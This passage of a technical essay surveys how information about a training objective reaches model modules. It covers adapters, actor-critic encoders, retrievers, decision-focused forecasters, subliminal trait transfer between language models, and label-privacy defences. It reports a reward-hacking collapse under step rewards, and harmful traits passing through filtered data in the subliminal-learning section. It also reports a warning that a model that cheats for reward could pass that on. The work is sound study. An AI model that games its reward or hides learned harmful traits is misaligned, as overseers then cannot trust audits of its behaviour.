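A rank-1 adapter did about as well as full training with every reward. Gernitis concludes that the stability of training, rather than how much information the reward contains, determines what size of adapter works. The runs were too short to support that conclusion. Each had 100 steps of 16 attempts, so the final-answer rewards contained at most 1,600 bits, and even the token scores may not have used up a rank-1 adapter's capacity. The test also used only 100 problems, too few to detect differences of a few points.

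However, training stability also affects which ranks work. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters solved 79.3% of a set of hard problems after training with a rank-1 adapter, 73.1% with rank 64 and only 4.7% with rank 128. These results came from a single random seed with fixed training settings. Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate separately for each setting and found that different ranks trained almost identically. The rank at which an adapter works is therefore weak evidence of how much reward information it contains. The 208-bit limit on Morris and colleagues' adapter doesn't depend on training stability, because it follows from the adapter's size.

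### What a few bits can do

If a model can already produce 1,024 behaviours, ten bits are enough to select one of them, however complicated each one is. Similarly, Morris and colleagues suggest that the model in their experiments already has the mathematical knowledge, and that training mostly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

Gernitis's results fit this explanation. Before training, at least one of four sampled answers was right for 53.5% of problems. After training on final answers, the model solved about 52% on the first attempt. The two tests used somewhat different settings, but training seems to have mainly taught the model to choose answers it could already find.

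The change can be one that nobody wanted. When Gernitis rewarded each reasoning step, the model learned to write more steps until it ran out of space and stopped giving answers. Accuracy fell to zero within 80 training steps, or about 1,300 attempts, at every rank including rank 1. Unusually large updates contributed to the collapse, but a rank-1 adapter still had enough capacity to learn a strategy that defeated the purpose of the training. An auditor who finds that a module received little reward information therefore can't infer that its behaviour changed little.

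### Actor and critic

Many reinforcement learning systems have two modules, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the value of the current situation. Value is the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. An action's advantage is how much better things went than the critic predicted. In PPO, a widely used algorithm, the advantage scales the actor's updates, as it did the planner's, while the critic minimises the squared error of its predictions.

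With a critic, the advantage differs from step to step, so one episode can pass more than one bit about the reward function to the actor. But the critic learned its predictions from earlier rewards, so over all of training the actor still can't receive more information than all the rewards contained.

The actor and the critic both need an encoder to turn screen images into features, and they can share one or have one each. With separate encoders, the critic's encoder receives gradients only from prediction errors. The actor's encoder receives only gradients weighted by the advantage and gradients from a small bonus for keeping the actor's actions varied.

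*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) uses an example to show why the actor's and critic's encoders should learn different things. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor needs only information about whether the current part is defective, while the critic needs the number of parts remaining, which determines how much reward is still to come. With only the critic's features, the actor couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones, and its best policy would be to reject everything.

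They then trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many generated levels, and estimated the mutual information between the features and several quantities. The table compares separate encoders with a shared one.

| What the features reveal | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the current situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
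| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Most of these results fit the assembly-line example. The actor's encoder specialises in actions, and the critic's in the level and in how the game unfolds. Surprisingly, the actor's features contained 37% more information about value than a shared encoder's (top row), even though the actor's encoder, unlike the shared one, no longer received gradients from value prediction.

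Garcin and colleagues tested whether the advantages had trained the actor's encoder to extract value information, or whether its input contained more of it. They divided the value information in the features by the value information in the screen images that the agent had collected. The actor's encoder extracted 90.1% of the available information and the shared encoder extracted 89.3%. This difference is not significant, so the actor's features contained more value information because the images had become more informative about value.

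The critic seems to have caused this through the actor's behaviour. Its predictions affect the advantages, which change the policy, and the policy determines which situations the agent encounters. When Garcin and colleagues gave only the critic an extra loss that arranges its features by value, the images the agents saw usually became more informative about value too. The agents also played worse, so the extra information wasn't just a result of better play.

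The percentages are rough because mutual information is hard to estimate for images. The estimates were sometimes lower for the images than for the features computed from them, which is impossible for the true values, so Garcin and colleagues capped the ratio at 100%. Their finding still shows a weakness in any measurement that uses only a module's features. Someone probing the actor's encoder would have found more value information and could easily have concluded that the encoder had become better at extracting it.

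With separate training, the actor's encoder extracted 52.3% of the available information about the level, down from 65.2%. This is probably an improvement, since an actor that recognises individual levels can memorise what to do in each one instead of learning to play.

### World models that predict value

Some systems plan with a world model, a module that predicts what would follow from an action. Engineers can train such a model to predict the next image, so it learns details of the environment whether or not they affect the reward. DeepMind instead trained MuZero, a game-playing system, to predict rewards, values and move probabilities. Its encoder turns the current position into a list of numbers, and another module updates that list for each imagined move. The losses compare the predictions with targets from play and search, without requiring the numbers to describe the board or the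 screen, and their gradients pass back through the imagined moves to the encoder.

Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning with the real environment. Take a set of policies π and a set of value functions *v*. For every state, the model has to match the real environment on

*r*(*s*, π) + γ E[*v*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the expected reward, *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. The model may ignore anything that doesn't affect this sum. On Garcin and colleagues' assembly line, it could leave out the colour of the parts if colour had nothing to do with defects.

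Value equivalence depends on the chosen policies. If the inspector in the example never accepts a defective part, a model can be value-equivalent for that policy without representing that accepting one ends the episode. It would then make wrong predictions about a policy that does accept defective parts. A world model trained this way may therefore contain a lot of information about the objective and still predict poorly what would happen if the system behaved differently.

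### Encoders that the reward gradient never reaches

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an encoder needs reward gradients. They blocked those gradients and instead trained the encoder to use the features of one screen image to pick out, from all the images in the batch, the one that came a few moments later. The images were randomly shifted, so matching exact pixel positions didn't help. With 512 images in a batch, each correct choice took 9 bits of information, and the task required no reward. The actor then learned from the finished features by ordinary reinforcement learning.

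These agents did about as well as or better than agents trained end to end in all six simulated robot tasks and in the three-dimensional mazes and laser-tag games that Stooke and colleagues tried. They did as well in five of eight Atari games but clearly worse in some others, including Breakout and Space Invaders. In the harder version of laser tag, an agent that relied on rewards alone never began to learn. It saw its opponents often but almost never tagged one, so its rewards contained almost no information. The separately trained encoder still learned to represent the opponents.

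Even with the gradients blocked, the reward influenced the encoder through its training images, because the actor collected them and the reward had shaped the actor's behaviour. In the mazes, Stooke and colleagues also made the reward affect the encoder more directly, by sampling images with a probability proportional to 1 plus the sum of the discounted rewards that followed, ignoring signs. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a goal, so the encoder trained on images from just before the goal up to 11 times as often as on images with no reward ahead. The agent did better than one trained end to end when sampling was weighted this way, but slightly worse when it was uniform.

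The Breakout results also suggest that the data matter. The shielded encoder did poorly when it learned alongside the actor. But when Stooke and colleagues trained it on recordings of partly trained agents and then froze it, a new actor matched end-to-end training. The encoder still received no reward gradients, but it learned from more useful images, which reinforcement learning had helped produce.

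The best evidence that an encoder can do without the reward comes from tasks it wasn't trained on. Stooke and colleagues trained one encoder on recordings from four simulated robot tasks, froze it, and used it to train agents on four others. These agents did at least as well as agents trained end to end. The new tasks' rewards could not have influenced the encoder, through gradients or data, except to the extent that they resembled the old ones.

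## Frozen models, retrievers and tools

Training can't store information in frozen weights. When Stooke and colleagues trained agents on new tasks with a frozen encoder, anything the agents learned from the rewards was therefore stored in the actor, which also had to adapt to the encoder's features. In general, the trainable modules around a frozen module learn both the objective and how to work with the frozen module.

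### An encoder trained through a frozen model

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained the image encoder of *Frozen* through a language model with 7 billion parameters that had learned only from text. The encoder turns a photograph into two vectors, each the size of a word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word at the model's input). The language model processes these vectors as if they were words before the caption. Training on about three million captioned images adjusts the encoder to make the real captions more probable.

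The gradient message for the vector *i*ₖ is the sum, over the caption's tokens *y*ₗ, of

∂ log *p*(*y*ₗ | *i*₁, *i*₂, *y*₁, …, *y*ₗ₋₁) / ∂*i*ₖ

The frozen weights determine *p*, so they also determine which changes to the vector would help. The encoder therefore learns to produce vectors that work for this particular language model.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested the system on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. As a control, they trained a version whose encoder always received a black image. That encoder could learn only one constant pair of vectors, which served as a fixed prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

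| What the encoder received | Trained on captions only | Trained on VQAv2 questions too |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 29.5 | 48.4 |
| Black images | 26.2 | 39.1 |

Training on the questions raised the black-image version's score by 12.9 points. The language model's weights were fixed and it received no information about the photographs, so the whole gain must have come from the two constant vectors. They probably made the model give short answers and favour common ones. A few thousand numbers at the input of a frozen model can evidently hold a useful amount of information about an objective.

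The factual knowledge stayed in the language model. The caption dataset replaces proper names with general words such as "person", so the encoder couldn't have learned facts about named people from it. Yet when the system was shown a photograph of an airplane and asked who invented it, it could name the Wright brothers. The encoder only had to indicate an airplane. When Tsimpoukelli and colleagues fine-tuned the language model as well, accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 29.5% to 24.0%. They attribute the drop to having so few captions compared with the pretraining text.

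A trainable module paired with a frozen one can change a great deal without improving on the objective. *Re³Rank* (2026) describes a document-ranking system in which a generator writes out its reasoning and a scorer uses that text. In one experiment, the scorer was trained on the original generator's text and then frozen. Reinforcement learning then trained the generator against it for 200 updates of 128 episodes each. The generator's behaviour moved steadily further from the original's, but the reward stayed flat. According to the paper, the updates had no consistent pattern to reinforce, and the scorer had come to rely on the original generator's style, which made text written differently harder for it to use.

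### Retrievers trained on the final answer

A retriever's stated job is to find documents relevant to a question, but engineers can train it on whether the generator's final answer is right. Suppose the retriever picks document *z* with probability *p*(*z*), and the generator then gives the right answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*|*z*). The system's overall probability of being right is *p*(*y*) = Σ *p*(*z*) *p*(*y*|*z*). If the retriever computes its probabilities from a score for each document with the usual softmax formula, the derivative of log *p*(*y*) with respect to the score of *z* is

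*p*(*z*) · [*p*(*y*|*z*)/*p*(*y*) − 1]

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened. The retriever gives a probability of 0.6 to a history of the bridge that leaves out the date, and 0.4 to a souvenir catalogue that mentions the date. The generator answers correctly 20% of the time with the history and 90% of the time with the catalogue, so *p*(*y*) is 0.48. The derivative is −0.35 for the history and +0.35 for the catalogue. Training makes the retriever favour the catalogue, although most people would call the history more relevant.

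The result also depends on the generator. If it could already give the date without a document, it would do equally well with either one, and both derivatives would be zero. So the retriever learns which documents help this particular generator, including those that supply facts it lacks.

Newer systems use reinforcement learning for this. *RouteRAG* (2025) trains a model that retrieves from text and from a graph of facts. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The second stage also rewards speed. Correct runs gain reward if they spend less time than average on retrieval and lose some if they spend more. A run that looks up a second source to confirm a correct answer may therefore score lower than one that doesn't.

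*Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate modules to rewrite the question, select documents and write the answer. Each module first learns its stated job from worked examples, and reinforcement learning then trains them together. The modules can drift from those jobs during this second phase. The drift is hard to measure because people disagree about which documents are relevant, whereas forecasts are easier to check because they can be compared with what happened.

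### Forecasters trained through an optimiser

Many systems forecast quantities such as travel time and then pass the forecasts to an optimiser, a program that finds the option with the lowest total. Suppose two routes will take 30 and 32 minutes. Forecasts of 50 and 55 minutes are far off but still lead the optimiser to pick the faster route, while forecasts of 32 and 31 are much closer but lead it to pick the slower one.

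Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training forecasters on the cost of the resulting decision. Let *c* be the true costs, *ĉ* the forecast, *w**(*ĉ*) the decision that would be best if the forecast were true, and *z**(*c*) the lowest cost anyone could have achieved. Their loss, known as regret, is

ℓ(*ĉ*, *c*) = *c*ᵀ*w**(*ĉ*) − *z**(*c*)

In the example, the first forecast has a regret of zero and the second a regret of two minutes. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the chosen route the same, so the derivative of regret is mostly zero. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute called SPO+, which gives the forecaster a usable gradient.

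A model can achieve low regret with an inaccurate forecast. If it predicts a cost of zero for every road, all routes tie, and the optimiser may happen to pick the best one. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) describes a variant of the loss that breaks ties to discourage such trivial solutions.

A perfect forecast would minimise both regret and ordinary prediction error. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, point out that all real models make errors and the loss determines which ones. For a self-driving car, mistaking a pedestrian for a tree matters far more than mistaking a garbage can for a tree. A model trained on the final task may therefore be less accurate overall and still lead to better decisions. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, also notes that more accurate predictions don't in general improve decisions.

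Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, measured how far the forecasts can move. They trained a network to predict the next day's returns for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index and, separately, for 100 large American companies. An optimiser used the predictions to build a portfolio, weighing expected return against risk. The training loss combined squared prediction error and regret in varying proportions.

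As regret's share of the training loss rose, decisions on new data improved but prediction error grew. With squared error alone, the forecasts for individual stocks were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With regret alone, the network consistently overestimated the returns of the stocks the optimiser bought most, by 0.5 to 1.5, and underestimated those of the stocks it bought least by similar amounts. If these figures are percentage points, an extra 0.5 a day would more than triple a stock's price in a year.

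These forecasts also stopped the optimiser's risk-aversion setting from increasing diversification. When no stock could make up more than a fifth of the portfolio, the forecaster trained on squared error led to portfolios averaging 6.1 stocks at the lowest level of risk aversion and 7.5 at the highest. The one trained on regret led to exactly five stocks, the minimum possible, at every level. The exaggerated differences in expected return apparently outweighed the penalty for risk.

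Lee, Bae and Jeon call these biases "features, not flaws". On the Dow stocks, though, mixtures of the two losses did better than regret alone. At a moderate level of risk aversion, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 0.52 with squared error alone, 1.31 with a mixture weighted three quarters towards regret, and 0.76 with regret alone. So at least some of the bias from training on regret alone did not help the portfolio.

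Their explanation for the bias is incomplete. If the optimiser may buy or sell any amount of each stock, the regret is

(μ − μ̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ̂) / 4λ,

where μ and μ̂ are the actual and predicted returns, Σ describes how the stocks move together and λ is the level of risk aversion. They argue that Σ⁻¹ tilts the errors and so creates the bias. But this formula is a weighted squared error, and accurate forecasts still minimise it. The limits on the portfolio are a more likely cause. If one stock already makes up the whole portfolio, predicting an even higher return for it changes nothing, so training has no reason to correct the exaggeration.

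Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, proved a general version of this. Under certain conditions, including that the same limits keep applying after a small change in the forecast, the gradient of regret is

∇ℛ = *P*(*ĉ* − *c*)

Ordinary training corrects the whole error *ĉ* − *c*. The matrix *P* removes any part of the error that can't affect the decision and rescales the rest. For example, suppose a portfolio holds two equally risky, uncorrelated stocks whose weights must add up to one. If both forecasts are 10 too high, the optimiser chooses the same portfolio as it would with correct forecasts, so the correction is zero. If they are 10 and 4 too high, only the difference affects the choice, so the correction is proportional to (3, −3) and leaves the average error of 7 in place.

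These uncorrected errors can matter once someone uses the forecaster for another task. Lee, Jin and Lee trained forecasters for two artificial problems and then changed the problems without retraining. One was a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The other was finding the fastest route between opposite corners of a grid of roads. The table gives regret as a percentage for their hardest data. PEAR is their method, which trains on the projected error and, for these problems, adds back a small amount of the part that the projection removed.

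| Task | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, same weight limit as in training | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Knapsack, much higher weight limit | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Road grid, between the other two corners | 14.0 | 43.4 | 21.4 |

On the task it had trained for, SPO+ had a third of the regret of ordinary training, but it lost this advantage at the higher weight limit. On the new journey across the grid, it had three times the regret of ordinary training. The gap on that journey was wider with the easiest data, where SPO+ had 9.38% regret and ordinary training had 0.14%. The SPO+ results varied considerably across the five runs, but ordinary training beat every decision-focused method on the new journey at all four levels of difficulty.

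For example, suppose a forecaster overestimates the travel time on both roads into a junction by five minutes and underestimates it on both roads out by five minutes. Every route through the junction still has the right total, so training on regret doesn't correct these errors. If drivers later cross the junction in another direction, they may take two of the overestimated roads in a row, and the predicted total is then ten minutes too high. The predictions of a forecaster trained on regret look like plain travel times but are partly specific to its original task.

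### Choosing among frozen tools

Selection can adapt a system to an objective without gradients. Suppose a company has *N* frozen search tools, tries each one in its system and keeps the one with the best score. The candidates existed before anyone scored them, so the scores can only affect which one the company installs. If *J* is the number of the chosen tool and *R* the reward function, then

I(*J*;*R*) ≤ H(*J*) ≤ log₂ *N*

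Choosing one tool from 1,024 candidates passes at most ten bits of information about the objective into the system. It passes fewer if one tool was likely to win from the start or if the scores are noisy. If all the tools are equally good and one wins by chance, the choice contains no information about the objective.

The ceiling applies to each choice, so the bits add up over several choices. A company that picks tools for five separate places in the system, from 1,024 candidates each, can transmit up to 50 bits. If engineers repeatedly make small changes to a tool's instructions and keep the better of two versions each time, 200 rounds can transmit up to 200 bits, close to the 208 bits that Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter could hold.

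All of this information is in the choice, so comparing the installed tool with the supplier's original would reveal no difference. Yet selection can greatly affect behaviour. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,024 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Selection can also favour the same biases as training. If a company chooses among forecasters by the profits of the resulting portfolios, the winner may exaggerate the differences between stocks, even though its makers trained it only for accuracy.

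### Traits that pass through training data

Engineers often train one model on text that another has written. If the first model was trained with reinforcement learning, this text indirectly connects the second to the reward. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that traits can pass between models even through text unrelated to those traits. The paper calls this subliminal learning.

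Their main experiment used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model:

1. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continued 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't in the required format, and they kept 10,000 of the remaining lists.
3. They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on these lists without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

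The student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Other animals and trees gave similar results, as did using short computer programs instead of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more worrying trait by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the filtered lists gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time. When the insecure-code teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems instead, its student gave harmful answers about 8% of the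 time, although the filter had removed every wrong answer and anything that seemed harmful.

Hidden references to the trait are an unlikely explanation. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences didn't change. Students based on a different model from the teacher didn't reliably pick up the trait either. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

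They also proved that some transfer is almost unavoidable when both models start from the same weights. For squared error, the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher. On any input, this changes the outputs by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that learns to imitate the new outputs takes the step η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

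Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. Unless it is exactly zero, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction and improves on the loss that trained the teacher, whatever the inputs were. The proof covers one small step and doesn't say how strong the effect will be.

In a test with handwritten digits, a teacher model learned to classify digits but also had extra outputs that played no part in its training. A student model learned to match only those extra outputs, on random inputs that contained no digits. The student could then classify real digits with high accuracy, provided that both models had started from the same weights or from weights matched to behave alike.

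None of the traits in these experiments came from reinforcement learning. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to cheat for reward might pass on this tendency through reasoning that looks harmless, but they didn't test this. The risk is most plausible in systems whose modules all come from one base model, for example if engineers train a summariser on text written by the planner.

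### Whether the models must share starting weights

Several studies from 2026 try to explain why transfer depends on the models being alike. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. This vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student learns a similar vector because the vector helps it predict those numbers, and so it also acquires the preference for cats. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of the learned preference. Since models represent concepts differently, one model's cat vector does little to help predict another's numbers.

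Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think accidental connections in the weights link animals to numbers. When they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This result supports the role of accidental connections. They also conclude that both models must start from the same weights to have the same accidental connections, but they didn't test this in the experiment because they never paired models with different weights. Contrary to Blank and colleagues' account, they found that students of teachers given an instruction did not learn a fixed steering vector.

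Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did pair different models. They used versions of Pythia, a 160-million-parameter language model, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They trained students with many different settings and counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than every student in a control group. The last column gives the median increase among those students only.

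| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Far more students beat the controls than chance would produce, even when both properties differed. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but they make it much stronger and more common. Cloud and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of about one point, because they averaged only five runs for most of their pairs. A few of Tang and colleagues' mismatched pairs showed strong transfer, though, with an increase of up to 61 points.

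Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of its finished text. This transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. A few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so it may be a more important route for transferring preferences than lists of numbers.

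### Adapters and optimisers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on low-rank adapters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training, the figure was 1.0% with a rank-2 adapter, 50.4% with rank 32 and 10.3% with rank 512. The rank that produced the strongest effect varied by animal, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

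The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The rank-32 student, trained with Qwen's default prompt, named wolves only 12.9% of the time when Nief and colleagues removed that prompt. In tests with cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the preference. A test with a different prompt could miss a trait that users would encounter.

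Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, and report that it also requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and obscured the signal from the trait. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia by training all the weights with plain gradient descent, though this required a much higher learning rate. So neither low-rank training nor an adaptive optimiser is necessary in general. Both may still matter a lot in larger models, since Pythia is more than 40 times smaller than the Qwen model in the other two studies.

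The optimiser can store a trait outside the model's weights. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the first moment, and uses it in every update. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, trained one student on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and another on neutral numbers, then copied only the running average from the first to the second. This left the second student's weights and outputs unchanged, but as it trained further on unrelated data, the copied average gradually changed its weights.

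This trace of the teacher's trait can make a student more or less like the teacher, depending on its later training. Xu took the full difference between the two students, in both weights and optimiser, and continued training in three specially designed ways. The difference changed the preference for owls, measured in log-likelihood, by −0.658 with one, +0.008 with another and +0.658 with the third. In 42 continuations on ordinary data, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13.

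## Ways to limit what a module learns of the objective

A seller that wants to protect its purchase records can hide each user's label from anyone who reads the gradient messages, or it can try to keep the platform's encoder from learning what predicts a purchase. Privacy researchers have mostly worked on hiding labels. They want the finished model to predict well, so they usually design their methods to leave the encoder's learning intact. These methods may therefore be of little use to an engineer worried about what a module has learned from a reward.

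### Noise that cancels out

Li and colleagues protect labels by adding zero-mean random noise to each gradient message before the seller sends it. The noisy message *g̃* therefore equals the original message *g* on average (E[*g̃* | *g*] = *g*). Because the encoder's update is linear in the message, it also equals the noiseless update on average.

How well noise hides the label depends on its direction. In the earlier example, the buyer's message was (−0.54, −0.72) and the non-buyer's was (0.06, 0.08), one unit apart. Noise at right angles to the line between them does not hide the label. Each message in the skin-cancer network has 1,600 dimensions, so most of the noise is wasted when it is spread evenly over all of them. Even large amounts of this noise left the direction attack's leak AUC above 0.9.

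Li and colleagues' main method, Marvell, looks for the noise that minimises the leak AUC of the best possible attack. That is hard to compute directly, so Marvell minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between buyers' and non-buyers' noisy messages, a measure of how different the two distributions are, summed over both directions. If the sum is ε, with ε below 4, no attack on a single message can have a leak AUC above

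1/2 + √ε/2 − ε/8.

The seller limits the total variance of the noise to *s* times the squared distance between the average buyer's message and the average non-buyer's. With *s* = 4 and all the noise along the line, the standard deviation in the example is 2, twice the distance between the messages. The sum ε is then 0.25, which limits the leak AUC to at most 0.72, and the best attack reaches 0.64. In the skin-cancer network, *s* = 4 reduced the leak AUC of both the length and direction attacks to about 0.5, at the cut and at the encoder's first layer.

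The encoder still learns because averaging over 10,000 users reduces the standard deviation of the noise to only 0.02. Averaging could also help an attacker. If a user's true message stayed the same, a platform that logged that user's messages over 16 passes through the data and averaged them would reduce the standard deviation to 0.5 and raise the leak AUC to 0.92. The true message changes during training, so a real attack would do worse. Li and colleagues left open whether old messages could help an attacker.

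### Model completion after the noise

In *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested Marvell and other protections against attacks on both the messages and the trained encoder. The table shows their results for a two-class version of NUS-WIDE, a set of web images. Scores for the length and direction attacks are points above chance. Scores for model completion are points above what the attacker could achieve with its 40 labelled examples and no trained encoder. The table also shows how many points the model's own score fell from 93.5.

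| Protection | Cost | Length attack | Direction attack | Model completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 23.8 |
| Sending only the largest gradient values | 0.2 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| Max-norm (noise along each message) | 0.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Marvell | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| Laplace noise | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 13.2 |

Marvell almost eliminated the leak from the messages, but the trained encoder gave the attacker nearly as large an advantage as before. This is to be expected, because Marvell's noise preserves the average update.

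Much stronger noise can stop model completion, but how much accuracy is lost depends on who holds the input data. On CIFAR-10, when the label holder had input data and an encoder of its own, Laplace noise reduced the attacker's advantage from 31.0 points to 1.2 and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points. When the attacker held all the input data, the largest reduction was from 42.8 points to 14.3, and accuracy fell by 25.1 points, from 65.7%. In the first case, the system could presumably rely more on the label holder's encoder. In the second, every prediction depended on the attacker's encoder, so the whole model performed poorly when that encoder had learned little about the task.

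### Splitting one gradient into several

Zmushko and colleagues found a way for a client that fine-tunes adapters on a server's language model to hide its gradients from the server without affecting training. For a fixed input and fixed adapter weights, backpropagation is linear in the gradient the client sends. The client can therefore send several random-looking vectors instead and combine the server's outputs to recover the result for the real gradient.

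Suppose the true message is (−0.54, −0.72). The client picks a random vector, (5, −3), and calculates a second, (10.54, −5.28), so that twice the first minus the second equals the true message. It sends one vector to each of two servers that don't communicate. Each server returns the adapter gradient for its own vector. The client then doubles the first result and subtracts the second, which gives exactly the adapter gradient for the true message.

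Zmushko and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sentiment labels from noisy gradients of this kind. Its accuracy on new examples was at most 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They also propose sending all the vectors to one server and keeping the multipliers secret, but this looks much weaker. The server returns one total for the whole batch, so the multipliers have to be the same for every text in it. The noise is also far larger than the true gradients, so in the example the second vector would be almost exactly twice the first for every text. A server could estimate that ratio by regression and subtract that multiple of the first vector from the second, which would leave the true gradients up to sign and scale.

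The adapter weights may also leak the gradient, because a server that receives them before and after an update could work it out from the difference. Zmushko and colleagues suggest never using the same server for two steps in a row, or running the steps in separate secure hardware environments.

None of this changes what the adapters learn. They get the exact gradient, so their features separate into clusters by label just as they would without protection. Zmushko and colleagues therefore needed another remedy for the features. The client trains two sets of adapters and combines their features *h*₁ and *h*₂ as

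(½ + ξ) *h*₁ + (½ − ξ) *h*₂,

where ξ is a secret random number, different for each feature. The two sets start out identical, so ξ cancels and the combined features are the model's original ones. They then receive different gradients and grow apart. At each step, the client also fits a linear classifier to each set's features and adjusts the adapters to make that classifier fail.

The next table compares the full method with ordinary fine-tuning. Leakage is the highest score among three attacks that use no labelled examples. Random guessing would score about 50, or 33 on MNLI.

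| Model and dataset | Accuracy lost (points) | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 0.4 | 99.1 | 62.6 |
| DeBERTa, QNLI | 0.4 | 99.1 | 74.6 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 5.0 | 91.5 | 37.4 |
| Flan-T5, SST-2 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 74.1 |
| Flan-T5, QNLI | 0.6 | 98.9 | 63.0 |
| Flan-T5, MNLI | 0.4 | 85.9 | 40.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, SST-2 | 1.6 | 99.3 | 68.9 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, QNLI | 0.3 | 85.5 | 62.9 |

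The accuracy shows that the adapters have still learned the task. The client's head is a single linear layer, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the features from both sets. A server with enough labelled examples could fit such a sum without knowing ξ. But someone who probed each set separately might find little sign of the task.

### Fake labels

The label holder can also change the labels. *Training on Fake Labels* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the real classes with a larger number of made-up ones. For example, the seller might randomly assign each buyer to class 1, 4 or 6 and each non-buyer to class 2, 3 or 5. The head learns to predict all six, and the seller adds up the probabilities of 1, 4 and 6 to get the probability of a purchase. The gradient messages no longer fall into two opposed groups. The seller also scales all messages in a batch to the same length and adds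 noise to the labels to hide how many classes there are.

On Avazu, an advertising dataset, this lowered the AUC of four attacks by about 0.45, which would bring a perfect attack close to chance. Jiang and colleagues report little loss of accuracy and better resistance to model completion than Marvell provides. But each made-up class belongs to only one real class, so the training labels contain all the information in the real ones. An encoder that helps the head predict purchases must still produce features that distinguish buyers from non-buyers.

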